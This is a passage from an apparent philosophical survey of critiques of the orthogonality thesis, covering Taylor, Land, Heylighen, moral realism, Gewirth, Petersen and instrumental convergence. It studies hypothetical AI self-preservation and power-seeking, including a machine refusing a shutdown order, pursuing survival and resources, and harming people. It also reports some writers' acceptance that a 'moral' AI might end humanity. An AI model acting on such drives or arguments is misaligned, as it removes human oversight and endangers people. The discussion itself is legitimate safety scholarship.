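If they are right, one argument for catastrophe fails, but a reflective superintelligence still might not share human values. They see some merit in the view that human extinction would be ethically best, and a superintelligence might come to agree. Whether there is a moral truth to find is a separate dispute. A superintelligence might also reflect too late. A reader in the same discussion imagined a machine that destroys all life, fills the galaxies with computers that prove theorems about Go, and only 30 million years later considers whether Go matters.

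### Choosing goals as part of intelligence

Müller and Cannon start from the ordinary idea of human-level intelligence and conclude that it already includes the choice of goals. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue more directly for defining intelligence this way in *Unsocial Intelligence*. They call intelligence a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "healthy" does. Anyone who defines it has to decide which abilities are worth having, so no definition is neutral. They see one such decision in what they call the instrumentality thesis, the view that intelligence is only a means to whatever ends an agent has.

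Blili-Hamelin and colleagues worry that researchers who define intelligence as skill at reaching given goals will tend to build machines that pursue their designers' goals and can't question them. If the definition included judging which goals are worth pursuing, researchers might instead aim for machines that form their own view of a task and sometimes refuse it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think the choice between obedient machines and machines that help people decide what to pursue is a question of values that no technical definition can settle.

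Others would call this kind of judgement wisdom and distinguish it from intelligence. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) treats wisdom as something that governs the pursuit of goals and that designers should provide for separately, because a system can pursue a goal brilliantly without asking whether the goal is worth pursuing. The paper grants that more intelligent systems deal better, on average, with distant consequences and with the people their actions affect, but it rejects the idea that wisdom is just intelligence with more computing power and better data.

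Whichever of these definitions we choose, the machine behaves the same way. A paperclip maximiser that outplanned all of humanity would be just as dangerous if we declined to call it intelligent. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues treat the instrumentality thesis and the orthogonality thesis as the same, but the first is about what the word "intelligence" covers and the second is about which minds could exist.

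Their proposal is more persuasive as advice to builders. A machine that can refuse bad orders is safer when a criminal controls it. But the same independence would let it refuse good orders, such as an order to shut down. It would share our view of what is worth pursuing only if someone had managed to give it that view. Its conduct would also be harder to predict from its instructions.

### Values that shift with understanding

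Häggström, building on a suggestion by Armstrong, considers how a machine's goal might change as the machine reflects, and asks which goals it could settle on. If the orthogonality thesis is true, it could settle on nearly any goal. If every sufficiently intelligent mind discovered the same morality and acted on it, there would be only one such goal. The number could also be somewhere in between, in which case designers would have to start the machine with a goal close enough to a good one that it could settle on.

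The obliqueness thesis takes this middle position. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* credits it to Jessica Taylor, who writes about the theory of AI. Taylor argues that some of a mind's values shift as its understanding grows, but that they don't converge on a single point. The name extends Bostrom's geometric metaphor, in which values unrelated to intelligence would be orthogonal to it. Values that converged as intelligence grew would lie on a diagonal, and Taylor thinks real minds have parts that do neither. Her very rough guess is that values are three degrees off the diagonal, though she admits she isn't sure what question she is answering with this number. She mainly disputes the strong form of the orthogonality thesis set out on Arbital, which holds that having a goal adds no difficulty beyond the difficulty of achieving it.

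One of her reasons is that goals presuppose an ontology, or a picture of what exists, and learning changes this picture. Suppose an AI's final goal is to save as many souls as possible, and its designers thought of a soul as an immaterial thing that outlives the body. The AI studies physics and neuroscience and concludes that no such thing exists. It might decide that nothing matters any more. It might protect living brains, conscious experiences, or records of people's memories, because each of these does part of what it thought souls did. Or it might devote all its resources to the tiny chance that it is wrong and souls do exist.

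The mind's old goal is a poor guide to this choice. If it still sees a tiny chance that souls exist, pursuing the goal means gambling on that chance. If it is certain they don't, every course of action saves zero souls, so the goal gives it no reason to prefer one over another. Häggström argues that goals last because a mind judges a new goal by its old one, but in the second case that test can't settle whether to adopt the new goal. Hume's point that a desire can vanish along with the false belief behind it doesn't tell us what the mind will want instead.

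Researchers have looked for a general way to carry a goal across such a change. The AI could find a function *f* that translates any state of the world from its new terms into the old ones. It could then score a state *x* as *U*(*f*(*x*)), where *U* is the score the old goal assigned to each state. This might work tolerably for paperclips, since someone who knows about atoms can still recognise a paperclip, although some arrangements of atoms will only half count as one. If the goal was about souls, nothing in the new description would correspond to them. Taylor doubts that there is a satisfactory general solution, but says that finding one would change her mind.

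Greater intelligence can also change preferences by making them consistent. A man who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples will pay a little for each swap until he has the fruit he started with and less money. A more intelligent agent would notice this and give up one of the three preferences. But giving up any one of them would make the rest consistent, so two agents who start with the same three preferences could end up with different ones.

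Taylor also argues that there may be no sharp distinction between an agent's beliefs and its values. Suppose a man thinks the chance of rain is 1/4. For him, carrying an umbrella is worth 6 units if it rains and −1 unit if it doesn't, because it is a nuisance to carry. His expected gain from carrying it is 1/4 × 6 − 3/4 × 1, or 0.75. His sister thinks the chance of rain is 2/5, but she cares only half as much about anything that happens when it rains. Her expected gain is 2/5 × 3 − 3/5 × 1, or 0.6, which is 0.8 times his. If they are otherwise alike, the same factor applies to every choice that depends on the rain, so they will always act alike, and nobody could tell from their behaviour who has which beliefs.

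*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) similarly concludes that nobody can objectively measure how goal-directed an AI system is. When researchers attribute a goal to a system, they learn how well a formal model fits it. This matters for the orthogonality thesis because everyone agrees that intelligence changes beliefs. If beliefs and values are interchangeable in describing a mind, it's hard to say which part is supposed to stay fixed. Taylor considers this one of her weaker arguments, and it doesn't apply to every machine. If an engineer stores a machine's probabilities in one file and its values in another, the two are separate in that machine, whatever its behaviour shows.

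Taylor uses logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, as a formal model of obliqueness. Many computer programs bet on the statements, a theorem prover settles the bets, and the market prices serve as the probabilities. Some statements can be neither proved nor disproved, so the prover never settles the bets on them. Their prices still have to fit the prices of other statements, but they don't have to end up at any particular value. Taylor suggests that values could behave the same way, partly shaped by reasoning and partly left open. The model shows that such a pattern is coherent, but it is an analogy, since logical induction models beliefs about mathematics, and wanting something may not be much like guessing whether a theorem is true.

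If the obliqueness thesis is right, it would mostly make a superintelligence's values harder to predict. Designers might specify a goal perfectly, but it could still change as the machine learned, and they would have no reason to expect it to change towards human values. One reader replied to Taylor that if superintelligences can end up with different values, it matters just as much which one people build. The thesis also makes it less clear what designers should aim for, because human values change too. A woman who thinks that surviving means keeping the same atoms may change her mind when she learns that physics doesn't distinguish one atom from another of the same kind. A machine given her earlier values would have different goals from one given her later values.

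### Intelligence as its own goal

The philosopher Nick Land thinks this drift in goals has a direction. As *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* presents his view, every capable agent eventually comes to want survival, resources and greater ability for their own sake, and above all more intelligence. Most people who write about AI instead treat these as things a mind would want for the sake of some further goal. Land doesn't expect the drift to make machines kind.

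The essay supports him by arguing that a mind that wants only paperclips would be at a disadvantage against rivals that want greater ability directly. The paperclip mind has to preserve its idea of a paperclip as its understanding of physics changes, keep wanting paperclips after learning that the goal was an accident of training, and reject changes to itself that would make it more adaptable. Its rivals don't have to do any of this, so the essay predicts that they would win a long enough contest. It also cites humans as evidence that goals broaden as intelligence grows, since a primate's desire for status and exploration has led to rockets and abstract mathematics. But most people who enjoy mathematics don't want intelligence above everything else, and they still have older desires, such as the taste for sugar.

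One commenter objected that an AI could know that its goal was an accident and not mind, just as people know that their love for their children is a product of evolution and go on loving them. Another doubted that competition favours intelligence so strongly, since ants are enormously successful. This commenter suggested that huge numbers of simple programs that copied themselves using few resources and adopted each other's techniques might outcompete a few brilliant ones. The author replied that ants aren't competing with people for control of the universe, and that if they were, people could change the ants' surroundings faster than the ants could adapt.

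A further objection is that a paperclip maximiser could want intelligence as a means to making paperclips. It could spend most of the universe's history becoming more intelligent and start making paperclips only near the end. Until then, it would act like a mind that valued intelligence for its own sake, and competition selects for behaviour rather than motives. The only remaining difference would be the resources it used to retain the idea of a paperclip, which the essay does not estimate. Christiano's toy model suggests that a small loss of efficiency would seldom decide a race, though small disadvantages would matter more in a contest lasting millions of years.

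The author argues that even a machine that had defeated all its rivals would face the pressure, because it would have to repair itself, control its own descendants and deal with surprises. The author compares it to Rome and the British Empire, which declined despite dominating their worlds. But those empires had enemies abroad and ambitious people at home, and a machine made up of copies of a single mind might have neither.

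The author also lists results that would count against the theory. One is that increasingly capable AI models keep exactly the goals developers trained them on, even as their understanding of the world changes greatly. Another is that, in complex environments, agents with narrow goals regularly beat agents that seek intelligence. These tests are useful, although a positive result in today's systems would be weak evidence about what happens over cosmic periods.

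On Land's view, a superintelligence's values would be easier to predict than on Taylor's, but no closer to ours. Intelligence can also grow in many directions, as another reader noted, so even a mind that wanted only more intelligence would have to choose among them. People could easily be in the way of whatever it chose. When a reader warned that a reflective AI would put itself before humans in a conflict, the author replied that the essay had not predicted peaceful coexistence.

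### Values that evolved with knowledge

Heylighen also thinks that intelligence and values are inseparable, but his reason is that a mind without values couldn't think efficiently enough to be intelligent. When a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry, the taste prevents a mistake that natural selection would otherwise have eliminated by killing the animal. Heylighen follows the psychologist Donald Campbell in calling such mechanisms vicarious selectors, and thinks that people have an immense number of them, including pain, curiosity and a sense of fairness. They direct attention as well as action. Vision, for instance, picks out dangers and opportunities and largely ignores the background.

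Without filters of this kind, a mind would face the frame problem of having far too many possibilities to consider. In Heylighen's example of chess, about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns give 30⁶⁰ sequences, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸. That is more than the number of particles in the universe, and everyday life is much less orderly than chess. He concludes that a mind that tried to build a neutral model of the world before asking what would serve its goal would never finish.

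Chess also shows the limits of this argument. Computers beat the best human players without examining 10⁸⁸ sequences, partly because they can judge which positions look promising. Heylighen is right that this is a kind of valuation and that intelligence needs one. But a chess program's valuation concerns only winning, not fairness or pain. A machine that made paperclips would likewise need to judge what matters for making paperclips. It would have to understand human values to the extent that people could help or hinder it, but it could do that without sharing them.

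Heylighen argues that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models, because their training selects both correct answers and answers that people find acceptable. Developers train these models on human writing to predict how a text will continue. Given the words "Killing innocent people is", a model will almost certainly add something like "wrong" or "evil", because that is what people write. Asked to design the most efficient possible paperclip factory, it won't suggest human flesh as a raw material, because hardly anything in its training makes this a plausible next step.

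His argument is the most hopeful of those discussed here, but some of his own claims weaken it. He considers it highly unlikely that the training texts include plans for murder or theft, though crime novels often do. He also says that developers have to train models to refuse some requests, because users will ask for help with bombs and blackmail, and that users can sometimes get around these refusals. Such training would hardly be necessary if a model's knowledge could not be separated from good values. In his account, a language model also takes its goals from whoever is using it, so the same abilities can serve many different ends.

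*General agents contain world models* (2025) defines an agent as a rule that takes in a goal and the history so far and gives out an action. Two numbers describe the agent's competence: the greatest complexity of goal it can handle, and a limit on how far its chance of success may fall short of a perfect agent's. Under this definition, one can change the goal, within the set of goals covered, without changing the agent's competence.

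As *orthogonality is expensive* explains, this flexibility takes extra effort. An agent with a single goal doesn't need to learn about features of its environment that are irrelevant to that goal, and it can exploit patterns that recur in its task. An agent that must be ready for any goal can't do either. Complete separation is therefore one end of a trade-off, and different designs will fall at different points. Many practical systems may be closer to Heylighen's animals, whose knowledge depends on what they need. But this would be equally true of a machine that needed paperclips and one that cared about people.

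If Heylighen is right about language models, a superintelligence of that type would probably share many human values, because it would have learned from human texts and because people prefer products that help them. None of the other critics' arguments gives us reason to expect this. A superintelligence with a different origin could have different values. Heylighen warns that if AI agents could copy themselves without human help, and the copies varied, natural selection would favour whichever copies spread best. The agents might evolve values that conflict with ours and, for example, compete with people for electricity.

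## Whether a superintelligence would find out what is right and act on it

Many people expect a very intelligent machine to be a good one because they think it would discover what is right. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, describe an unspoken assumption that as AI systems become more intelligent they will also become more moral. The usual philosophical argument for this starts from moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. To get from moral realism to a machine that is safe for people takes five steps:

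1. There are moral truths.
2. A superintelligence would learn them.
3. Learning them would motivate it to do what is right.
4. This motive would win against its other motives.
5. What is right would be good for humans.

The argument needs all five steps to be true. Someone who gives each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument about 33%. This isn't the chance that a superintelligence would treat people well, since it might do so for other reasons, such as careful design.

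### Whether a machine could learn moral truths

In a 2020 survey of philosophers that Dung cites, about 65% of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 26% favoured anti-realism. Armstrong left this dispute out of his defence of the orthogonality thesis because no experiment can currently settle it. He asked instead what goals programmers could give a machine. Nobody expects a cruise missile to refuse to explode because people will die, and he wondered whether an "ultra-smart bomb" would be any different.

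The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* (2023), makes the realist case against the thesis. He is about 85% confident in moral realism. He also offers a wager that if realism is false, nothing matters, so we lose nothing by assuming it's true. He gives the wager a one-half chance of being sound, which raises his figure to 92.5%. But a wager is at best a reason for people to act as if realism were true. It can't make a machine more likely to discover moral truths, because a machine can discover them only if they exist, so the relevant figure is 85%.

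Bentham's Bulldog expects a superintelligence to find moral truths because it would be good at reasoning in general. He argues that it would have to know calculus to take over the world, and would surely know that there can't be a married bachelor. Nobody learns these facts by observation, so a mind that can grasp them should be able to grasp moral facts too. He grants that we can imagine a brilliant paperclip maximiser, but compares it to a being that reasons perfectly about everything except evolution, which it thinks is false. We can imagine such a being too, but we wouldn't expect it to exist.

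One commenter on the essay, also a realist, compared the possible sets of beliefs to a giant spider's web with many clusters, each a set of beliefs that fit together perfectly. Reasoning leads a mind along the strands towards some cluster, but nothing marks the true one, so a mind that starts in the wrong place may never reach it. Bentham's Bulldog answered that people who reflect can come to see new truths, as well as tidy up the beliefs they already have.

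Even if he is right, a machine could be wrong about morality and still build excellent factories, and that success would give it no reason to look for its mistake. Mathematics is different because errors in calculus would make the factories collapse, so the machine would have to correct them to succeed.

According to *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025), the philosopher David Pearce holds that pleasure and pain reveal what is valuable and what is bad, so any advanced AI that could examine its own pleasure and pain would automatically discover this moral truth. The argument applies only to a machine that feels something. Bentham's Bulldog thinks a machine able to destroy the world would plausibly be conscious. If it weren't, he expects it would try to become conscious, just as a rational person would want to try a new kind of experience that many aliens said was good. But a paperclip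 maximiser would try to become conscious only if it expected this to lead to more paperclips.

### Whether knowing what is right would motivate it

Suppose a superintelligence does learn what is right. Moral internalism is the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act right is thereby motivated, at least somewhat, to do it. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) stresses that internalists consider this link necessary, so no one could sincerely judge stealing wrong and have no motivation to avoid it. Externalists think someone could, and that people who care about acting rightly have some further desire to do so.

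If moral realism and internalism are both true, and moral truths are knowable, it seems to follow that a superintelligence must be moral. Dung takes this argument from earlier work by Häggström. In the 2020 survey, about 41% of the metaethicists favoured internalism and 45% externalism. If their views on realism and internalism were unrelated, about 27% would accept both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the true share is probably smaller.

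The standard objection to internalism is the amoralist, a person who knows what is right and doesn't care. A hypothetical example is a professor of moral philosophy who writes excellent papers and gives her friends wise advice, but has no inclination to do what she says people ought to do. Psychopaths may be real examples. An externalist would say that the professor does know what is right, and that a superintelligence could be like her.

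An internalist can't say this, but Dung points out that internalists don't usually deny that such a professor could exist, only that she is making sincere moral judgements. She may use "wrong" to mean only what other people call wrong, or she may lack the concept. Either way, her lack of motivation disqualifies her, however intelligent she is. Internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, and it doesn't predict that a mind will start to care once it has learned enough. So if a superintelligence says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, internalism implies only that it didn't sincerely judge that killing is wrong, which Dung says is "not comforting".

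A realist could reply that a machine without real moral judgements would have a gap in its understanding, which a superintelligence shouldn't have. But this gap wouldn't make the machine less capable. A machine that predicted perfectly which jokes would make people laugh could write very successful comedies without finding any of the jokes funny, even if we said that it didn't truly understand humour.

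*Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral realism is true and a future AI is a genuine moral agent, it will adopt the objective values whether or not its designers want it to. This depends on what "genuine moral agent" means. If it means an agent that acts on moral truths, the conclusion is true by definition, but a superintelligence might not be such an agent. The conclusion doesn't follow if the term means an agent that has moral obligations, because the paper says that moral agents can break moral laws.

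Many internalists hold the weaker view that moral judgements motivate only people who meet some condition, such as being psychologically normal or practically rational. A superintelligence might not meet that condition. Even on the stronger view, a moral judgement guarantees only some motivation, and Bostrom points out that a stronger desire could override it. *Meta-ethics and AI* gives the example of someone who feels compassion for homeless people but never forms a plan to help them.

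Bentham's Bulldog replies that people fail to do what they know is best because their wills are weak, and that a fully rational machine wouldn't have this problem. But weakness of will means acting against one's own overall judgement about what to do. A machine that judges killing to be morally wrong, but also judges making paperclips to be more important than morality, does not act against its overall judgement when it kills to make paperclips. Bentham's Bulldog also doubts that a machine would have such a fixed desire, because developers train AI systems and can't write desires into them directly. But training can also produce strong desires, as evolution did in humans.

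The philosopher Peter Railton has a different reason to expect good values. According to Dung, Railton suggests that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to evidence may depend on each other, and cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If he is right, it would be hard to remove a machine's moral sensitivity without damaging its intelligence. Dung answers that the orthogonality thesis concerns goals, so a superintelligence could be the best moral reasoner and still want only paperclips. This answer works if Railton means only that intelligence brings moral understanding. If he means that it also brings concern for others, he is describing a goal that a mind must have in order to acquire some ability, which is the kind of connection Dung says a critic of the thesis has to find. The evidence from psychopaths is about human brains, so it is weak evidence about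 whether machines have to work the same way.

Dung considers the objection that people often revise their final goals. He replies that people's real final goals may be biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. Hunger strikers are a difficult case for this reply, because they still feel the drive to eat but refuse food for the sake of something they think is more important. He also replies, more safely, that humans and AI systems are very different, so the thesis could be true of machines even if it isn't true of us.

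He also finds some support for the thesis in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to get as much reward as it can. Developers can train a system to pursue almost any reward skilfully, including meaningless ones. Some systems that play video games have learned to move in circles endlessly because this earns points. He leaves open whether a superintelligence could also be trained to pursue almost any reward, since only certain kinds of reward may produce the ability to do a wide range of difficult tasks.

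### Whether some goals are irrational

If moral knowledge alone doesn't motivate, rationality might. Bentham's Bulldog argues that some aims are irrational and that a fully rational mind would give them up. His example is Parfit's man who never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. The man knows that the pain will hurt as much as on any other day and that "Tuesday" is only a name in a calendar. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that the man would care about all days equally if he became fully rational. In the same way, he thinks, a superintelligence would see that pleasure is worth pursuing and that paperclips aren't.

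The philosopher Sharon Street defends the man by imagining his life in detail. *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen, 2016) retells her story of Hortense, who books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little money on the anaesthetic. Hortense knows that when Tuesday comes she will care about the pain and cancel, so she has to plot against herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. Her Tuesday self will know every detail of the plot. She seems more like two people in conflict than one person with an odd preference.

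In Street's other version, a man called Indy has evolved so that pain leaves him calm on Tuesdays, as it might leave a Buddhist monk calm on hot coals. He has no conflict with himself, and it no longer seems irrational for him to choose pain on a Tuesday. The philosopher Richard Chappell, in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), replies that Indy avoids suffering just as we do and happens not to suffer on Tuesdays. Chappell tests this by offering him a choice between moderate suffering on a Wednesday and intense suffering on a Tuesday while a machine makes him believe it is Wednesday. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he isn't really indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, he accepts agony because of the day of the week, which seems as irrational as ever.

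Chappell's test makes it hard to deny that something is wrong with the preference. But as Bostrom says in reply to Parfit, an extremely intelligent mind could still have an irrational preference. A commenter on Bentham's Bulldog's essay observed that Parfit's man isn't missing any facts, so it's unclear what he would learn by becoming more intelligent. An argument that assumes a very intelligent mind would also be rational in Parfit's sense assumes what it is supposed to prove.

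Hortense is different because her preferences work against one another. Petersen points out that she breaks Bostrom's own rule that an agent has reason to keep its goals the same over time. A more intelligent Hortense might well try to resolve this conflict. But this gives us no reason to expect a paperclip maximiser to change, since its desire for paperclips is the same every day.

### From "I need this" to "others have a claim to it"

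The philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to show that any agent with purposes has to respect other agents or contradict itself. His argument, from *Reason and Morality* (1978), doesn't assume that the agent has any sympathy or moral beliefs. In outline, each agent has to reason as follows:

1. I act voluntarily for some purpose.
2. I therefore regard my purpose as good, in the sense that I value achieving it.
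3. Whatever my purpose is, I need freedom and well-being to achieve it.
4. My freedom and well-being are therefore necessary goods for me.
5. I therefore have a right to them, which means that others ought not to interfere with them.
6. I have this right because I am an agent, so every other agent has it too.

Gewirth called the conclusion the Principle of Generic Consistency. It requires each agent to respect the freedom and well-being of others as well as its own. Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, proposes using the principle to make powerful AI systems safe. A paperclip maximiser has a purpose and needs freedom to achieve it, so if the argument works, the maximiser can't kill people without contradicting itself. Kornai notes that freedom and well-being resemble what Bostrom expects almost any agent to want as means to its goals. This makes the first four steps of the argument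 plausible for a machine.

The fifth step is the problem. A chess player must keep her king safe to win, and she will do all she can to protect it, but she doesn't conclude that her opponent has a duty not to attack it. Similarly, a paperclip maximiser needs freedom and will fight to keep it, but it could do so without thinking that anyone owes it freedom. If it claims no right for itself, there is no right for the sixth step to extend to others.

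Gewirth anticipated this objection and argued that an agent which denies having a right to freedom has to accept that others may take its freedom away, which contradicts its judgement that it must have freedom. But "may" here refers to what is allowed, while "must" refers to what the agent needs to achieve its goals. A chess player can accept without contradiction that the rules allow her opponent to attack her king and that she must protect it to win.

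Fuenmayor and Benzmüller, in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019), translated Gewirth's argument into formal logic and proved its conclusion with Isabelle, a program that checks proofs. An ordinary laptop can verify the whole proof in under a second. To make it work, they had to add premises that Gewirth hadn't stated. Simplified, the added premises are:

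- If something is necessarily good for an agent, and it is possible, it ought to be the case.
- If something ought to be the case, it ought to be possible.
- Somebody interferes with a thing exactly when that thing is no longer possible.

These premises imply that my freedom ought to exist, that it ought to be possible, and so that nobody ought to interfere with it. The first premise moves from "good for me" to "ought to be the case", and the formula doesn't specify whose "ought" this is. A paperclip maximiser could agree that it ought to protect its freedom in order to make paperclips, but it doesn't follow that anyone else ought to do anything. The computer check confirmed that Gewirth's conclusion follows from these premises, but an agent that rejects the first one can avoid the conclusion. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller say they are not trying to defend Gewirth's theory.

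The realist arguments about pleasure have a similar gap. A machine that felt pain might learn that its own pain is bad for it. To care about ours, it would have to conclude that pain is bad whoever feels it. Bentham's Bulldog, following Parfit, thinks the distinction between oneself and others is arbitrary. But the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought the distinction was "real and fundamental", and he didn't see how anyone could prove that a rational person should ignore it.

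Kornai hoped to restrict a machine's moral conduct with the certainty of mathematics, which guarantees that no machine, however intelligent, can square the circle with ruler and compass. But a machine could still violate Gewirth's principle, even if doing so meant contradicting itself. Kornai admits that contradicting oneself is not very painful, and that people do it whenever they eat a slice of cheesecake they know they shouldn't have.

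A machine that accepted the principle would also have to recognise humans as agents. Kornai points out that few people hesitate to poison termites, and a machine far more intelligent than us might see us as little more than automata. One of his suggestions is to build machines that can recognise agents and value this ability too much to give it up. This might work, but designers would have to give the machine the right values, the difficult task the proof was supposed to make unnecessary.

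He also hopes for a theorem showing that any system of logic too weak to prove Gewirth's principle would be weaker in other ways too. Machines that respected the principle would then outcompete the rest and restrain them. He calls these ideas speculative. Even if somebody proved such a theorem, the winning machines would be those that could prove the principle, and they might not act on it.

Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori, in *Safety without alignment* (2023), call this difficulty "Hume's problem". They imagine an AI that has both a theorem prover and a set of learned drives, and ask which should control the other. In humans, drives often override reasoning. Nobody can commit suicide by holding their breath, for example, because older parts of the brain take over. But reasoning sometimes overrides drives, as when people volunteer for dangerous missions on principle. Kornai and colleagues leave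 the question open and propose testing different designs in a closed environment where the AI can only prove theorems. It would be useful to know if a design that put reasoning in charge was safe, but that machine would obey its moral conclusions because its builders had designed it to, and a more intelligent machine with a different design might not.

### Learning a goal from the people who set it

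Petersen argues that a machine could come to respect other people's goals by working out what its own goal means. He starts from Bostrom's view that programmers can't write a complex goal into a machine in full, so the machine will have to learn it. Even "make paperclips" is complex, because a maximiser would have to decide whether to count staples, or clips 20 nanometres long that can't hold any paper. It would also have to decide whether something is still a paperclip if nobody could ever use it because the machine has turned all the paper and people into paperclips. If paperclips have to be potentially useful, the maximiser is much less dangerous.

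It's puzzling how any mind could learn a final goal. If it changes the goal for a reason, that reason seems to have been its real goal all along, as in Häggström's answer to Lindenfors. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary and it hasn't learned anything. Petersen replies that people seem to learn final goals anyway. When Scrooge comes to value good cheer more than money, we think he has improved. Petersen suggests that such changes are guided by coherence, or how well all of a mind's beliefs and goals fit together.

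Petersen argues that a coherent agent has to cooperate with its future selves. Because a computer program can be copied or split, there is no sharp line between its future self and a descendant that shares its goal. He extends this to the past. The designers of a machine built to make paperclips are its predecessors, so it should ask why they wanted paperclips, and it will discover that they wanted useful ones. Even if the designer was a mad scientist who wanted revenge on her former boss at an office supply shop, the machine will see that her goals are connected to other people's. It will end up trying to reconcile everyone's goals, which Petersen thinks is more or less what ethical reasoning is.

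Petersen's move from successors to predecessors is doubtful. A paperclip maximiser has a reason to care about its successors, because they will make paperclips. Its predecessors' wishes explain where its goal came from, but satisfying them may not produce any more paperclips. A woman whose parents raised her to take over the family bakery can understand exactly what they hoped for and still become a dentist. Petersen's argument is better when the machine doesn't yet know its goal and treats its designers' intentions as the standard for getting it right, but designers would have to make it do that. Petersen mentions Bostrom's worry that a machine rewarded whenever its camera shows a pile of paperclips might learn to stare at photographs of paperclips.

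Coherence doesn't guarantee kindness either. Petersen cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who thought there could be a perfectly coherent Caligula who aimed to cause as much suffering as possible. Petersen also concedes that his argument doesn't apply to goals simple enough to specify in advance. If engineers could define a paperclip by its exact alloy, shape and size, a machine might pursue that goal without having to learn anything about what people want. He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%, and thinks people should proceed very carefully.

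In *Superintelligence as Moral Philosopher* (2017), the philosopher Joseph Corabi argues that a superintelligence's motives will probably be more complicated than most writers suppose, and that there is a realistic possibility that moral reasoning will leave it unable to act because the goals it adopts conflict. He draws no firm conclusion. A paralysed superintelligence would not kill anyone, but it would be useless, so its developers would probably keep changing the design until it could act. The changes that let it act might also stop its moral doubts from having any effect.

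### Clever people and good causes

Aaronson bases his optimism on history. He accepts only what he calls the "Pretty Large Angle Thesis", that intelligence does not determine goals but the two are not fully independent. He describes the Second World War as an enormous test of the orthogonality thesis. The Nazis had professors on their side, but he thinks they were mostly second-rate, with exceptions such as Werner Heisenberg. The Allies had many of the best scientists and the philosophers who made sense. In his view, the more moral side won partly because its morality attracted more intelligent people.

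This argument is about how good causes gain clever supporters, and it could be true even if cleverness never made anyone good. Many of the scientists Aaronson lists were Jewish, and the Nazis' persecution gave them a strong reason to oppose Germany, regardless of their intelligence. Armstrong describes scientists' ethics as "all over the map". His examples include the physicist Philipp Lenard, a Nobel laureate who supported Hitler, and Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological warfare programme. Neither Aaronson's list nor Armstrong's is a proper sample, so we can't use them to measure how closely intelligence and morality are related.

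In a summary of his paper, Dung presents Aaronson's point as evidence that intelligence helps people reach moral insights. He grants that a superintelligence might have such insights too but argues, for the reason Bostrom gives, that it would usually have no reason to change its goals to fit them. The physicists who opposed Hitler presumably already had the sympathy for others that Hume thought such insight requires.

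Aaronson has a more modest argument that avoids this reply. He says that a powerful AI may have several goals, which might be vague or changeable, and that if one of them is to pursue and apply wisdom, the AI won't harvest the iron in our blood to make paperclips. This may well be true, but the machine would have to have that goal, and the goal would have to outweigh the others.

### Whether what is right would be good for humans

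A superintelligence that discovered what is right and did it might still be bad for us. Dung notes that if human extinction were morally good, a moral superintelligence might bring it about, and he thinks we probably ought not to resist then. Bentham's Bulldog agrees that if it's objectively good to kill us, we should be killed. He also thinks it would plausibly be fine if a machine that cares only about its own pleasure turned the world into paperclips, because the machine might enjoy the world so much more than we do that total pleasure would be greater.

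Kornai gives a less extreme example, in which AI systems decide on moral grounds to get rid of everyone except one family, like Noah's, and start again. Gewirth's principle would forbid this, since it protects the freedom and well-being of every agent. A theory on which only the total amount of pleasure matters might permit it. So anyone who hopes a superintelligence will discover the moral truth needs some idea of what that truth is.

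People would also have trouble telling a moral superintelligence from a dangerous one. Suppose a machine argued, in terms too difficult for us to follow, that it would be right to replace humanity with something better. It might have discovered an unwelcome truth, but it might also be mistaken, or want our resources and be using the argument as an excuse.

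## How instrumental reasoning leads from harmless goals to conflict

If the orthogonality thesis is true, a superintelligent machine could have a single, seemingly harmless goal, such as calculating the decimals of pi. It doesn't follow that the machine would harm anyone, since it might run on one computer forever. Even if moral insight wouldn't stop it from doing harm, it would still need a reason to do harm.

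Bostrom describes three ways to predict what a superintelligence will do. If its designers know how to give it a goal, we can expect it to pursue that goal. If someone made it by copying a human brain, it may keep that person's motives. And if we know almost nothing about its final goals, we may still be able to work out what would help it achieve nearly any of them. Bostrom calls this idea instrumental convergence, and it leads him to expect that many intelligent agents will pursue survival and resources. More intelligent agents should be easier to predict in this respect because they are more likely to notice what would help them, though their exact methods might still surprise everyone.

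### Means that serve almost any goal

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had made a similar argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). *Instrumental succession*, a paper on the gradual transfer of agency to AI, says that he used "drives" to mean tendencies, not anything psychological. Bostrom avoids the word because it suggests an urge. Nobody has a drive to file tax returns, for example, but most people have a reason to, since trouble with the tax office would interfere with whatever else they want.

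Survival is the simplest case. An agent with a goal for the future can usually do more to achieve it by continuing to exist, even if it places no value on its own life. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* repeats AI researcher Stuart Russell's well-known version of this point, that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. But the agent has this reason to survive only if its survival makes a difference to the goal. A program that can copy itself may have no reason to avoid losing one copy if another will carry on the work.

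Self-improvement is useful because a more intelligent agent tends to make better decisions. For the same reason, an agent will often want information, although information that won't change its decisions is useless to it. Intelligence also has drawbacks, and an agent with access to good advice may not need much of its own. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. He thinks the incentive to self-improve would be very strong for an agent that has nearly unlimited ambitions and could become the first superintelligence.

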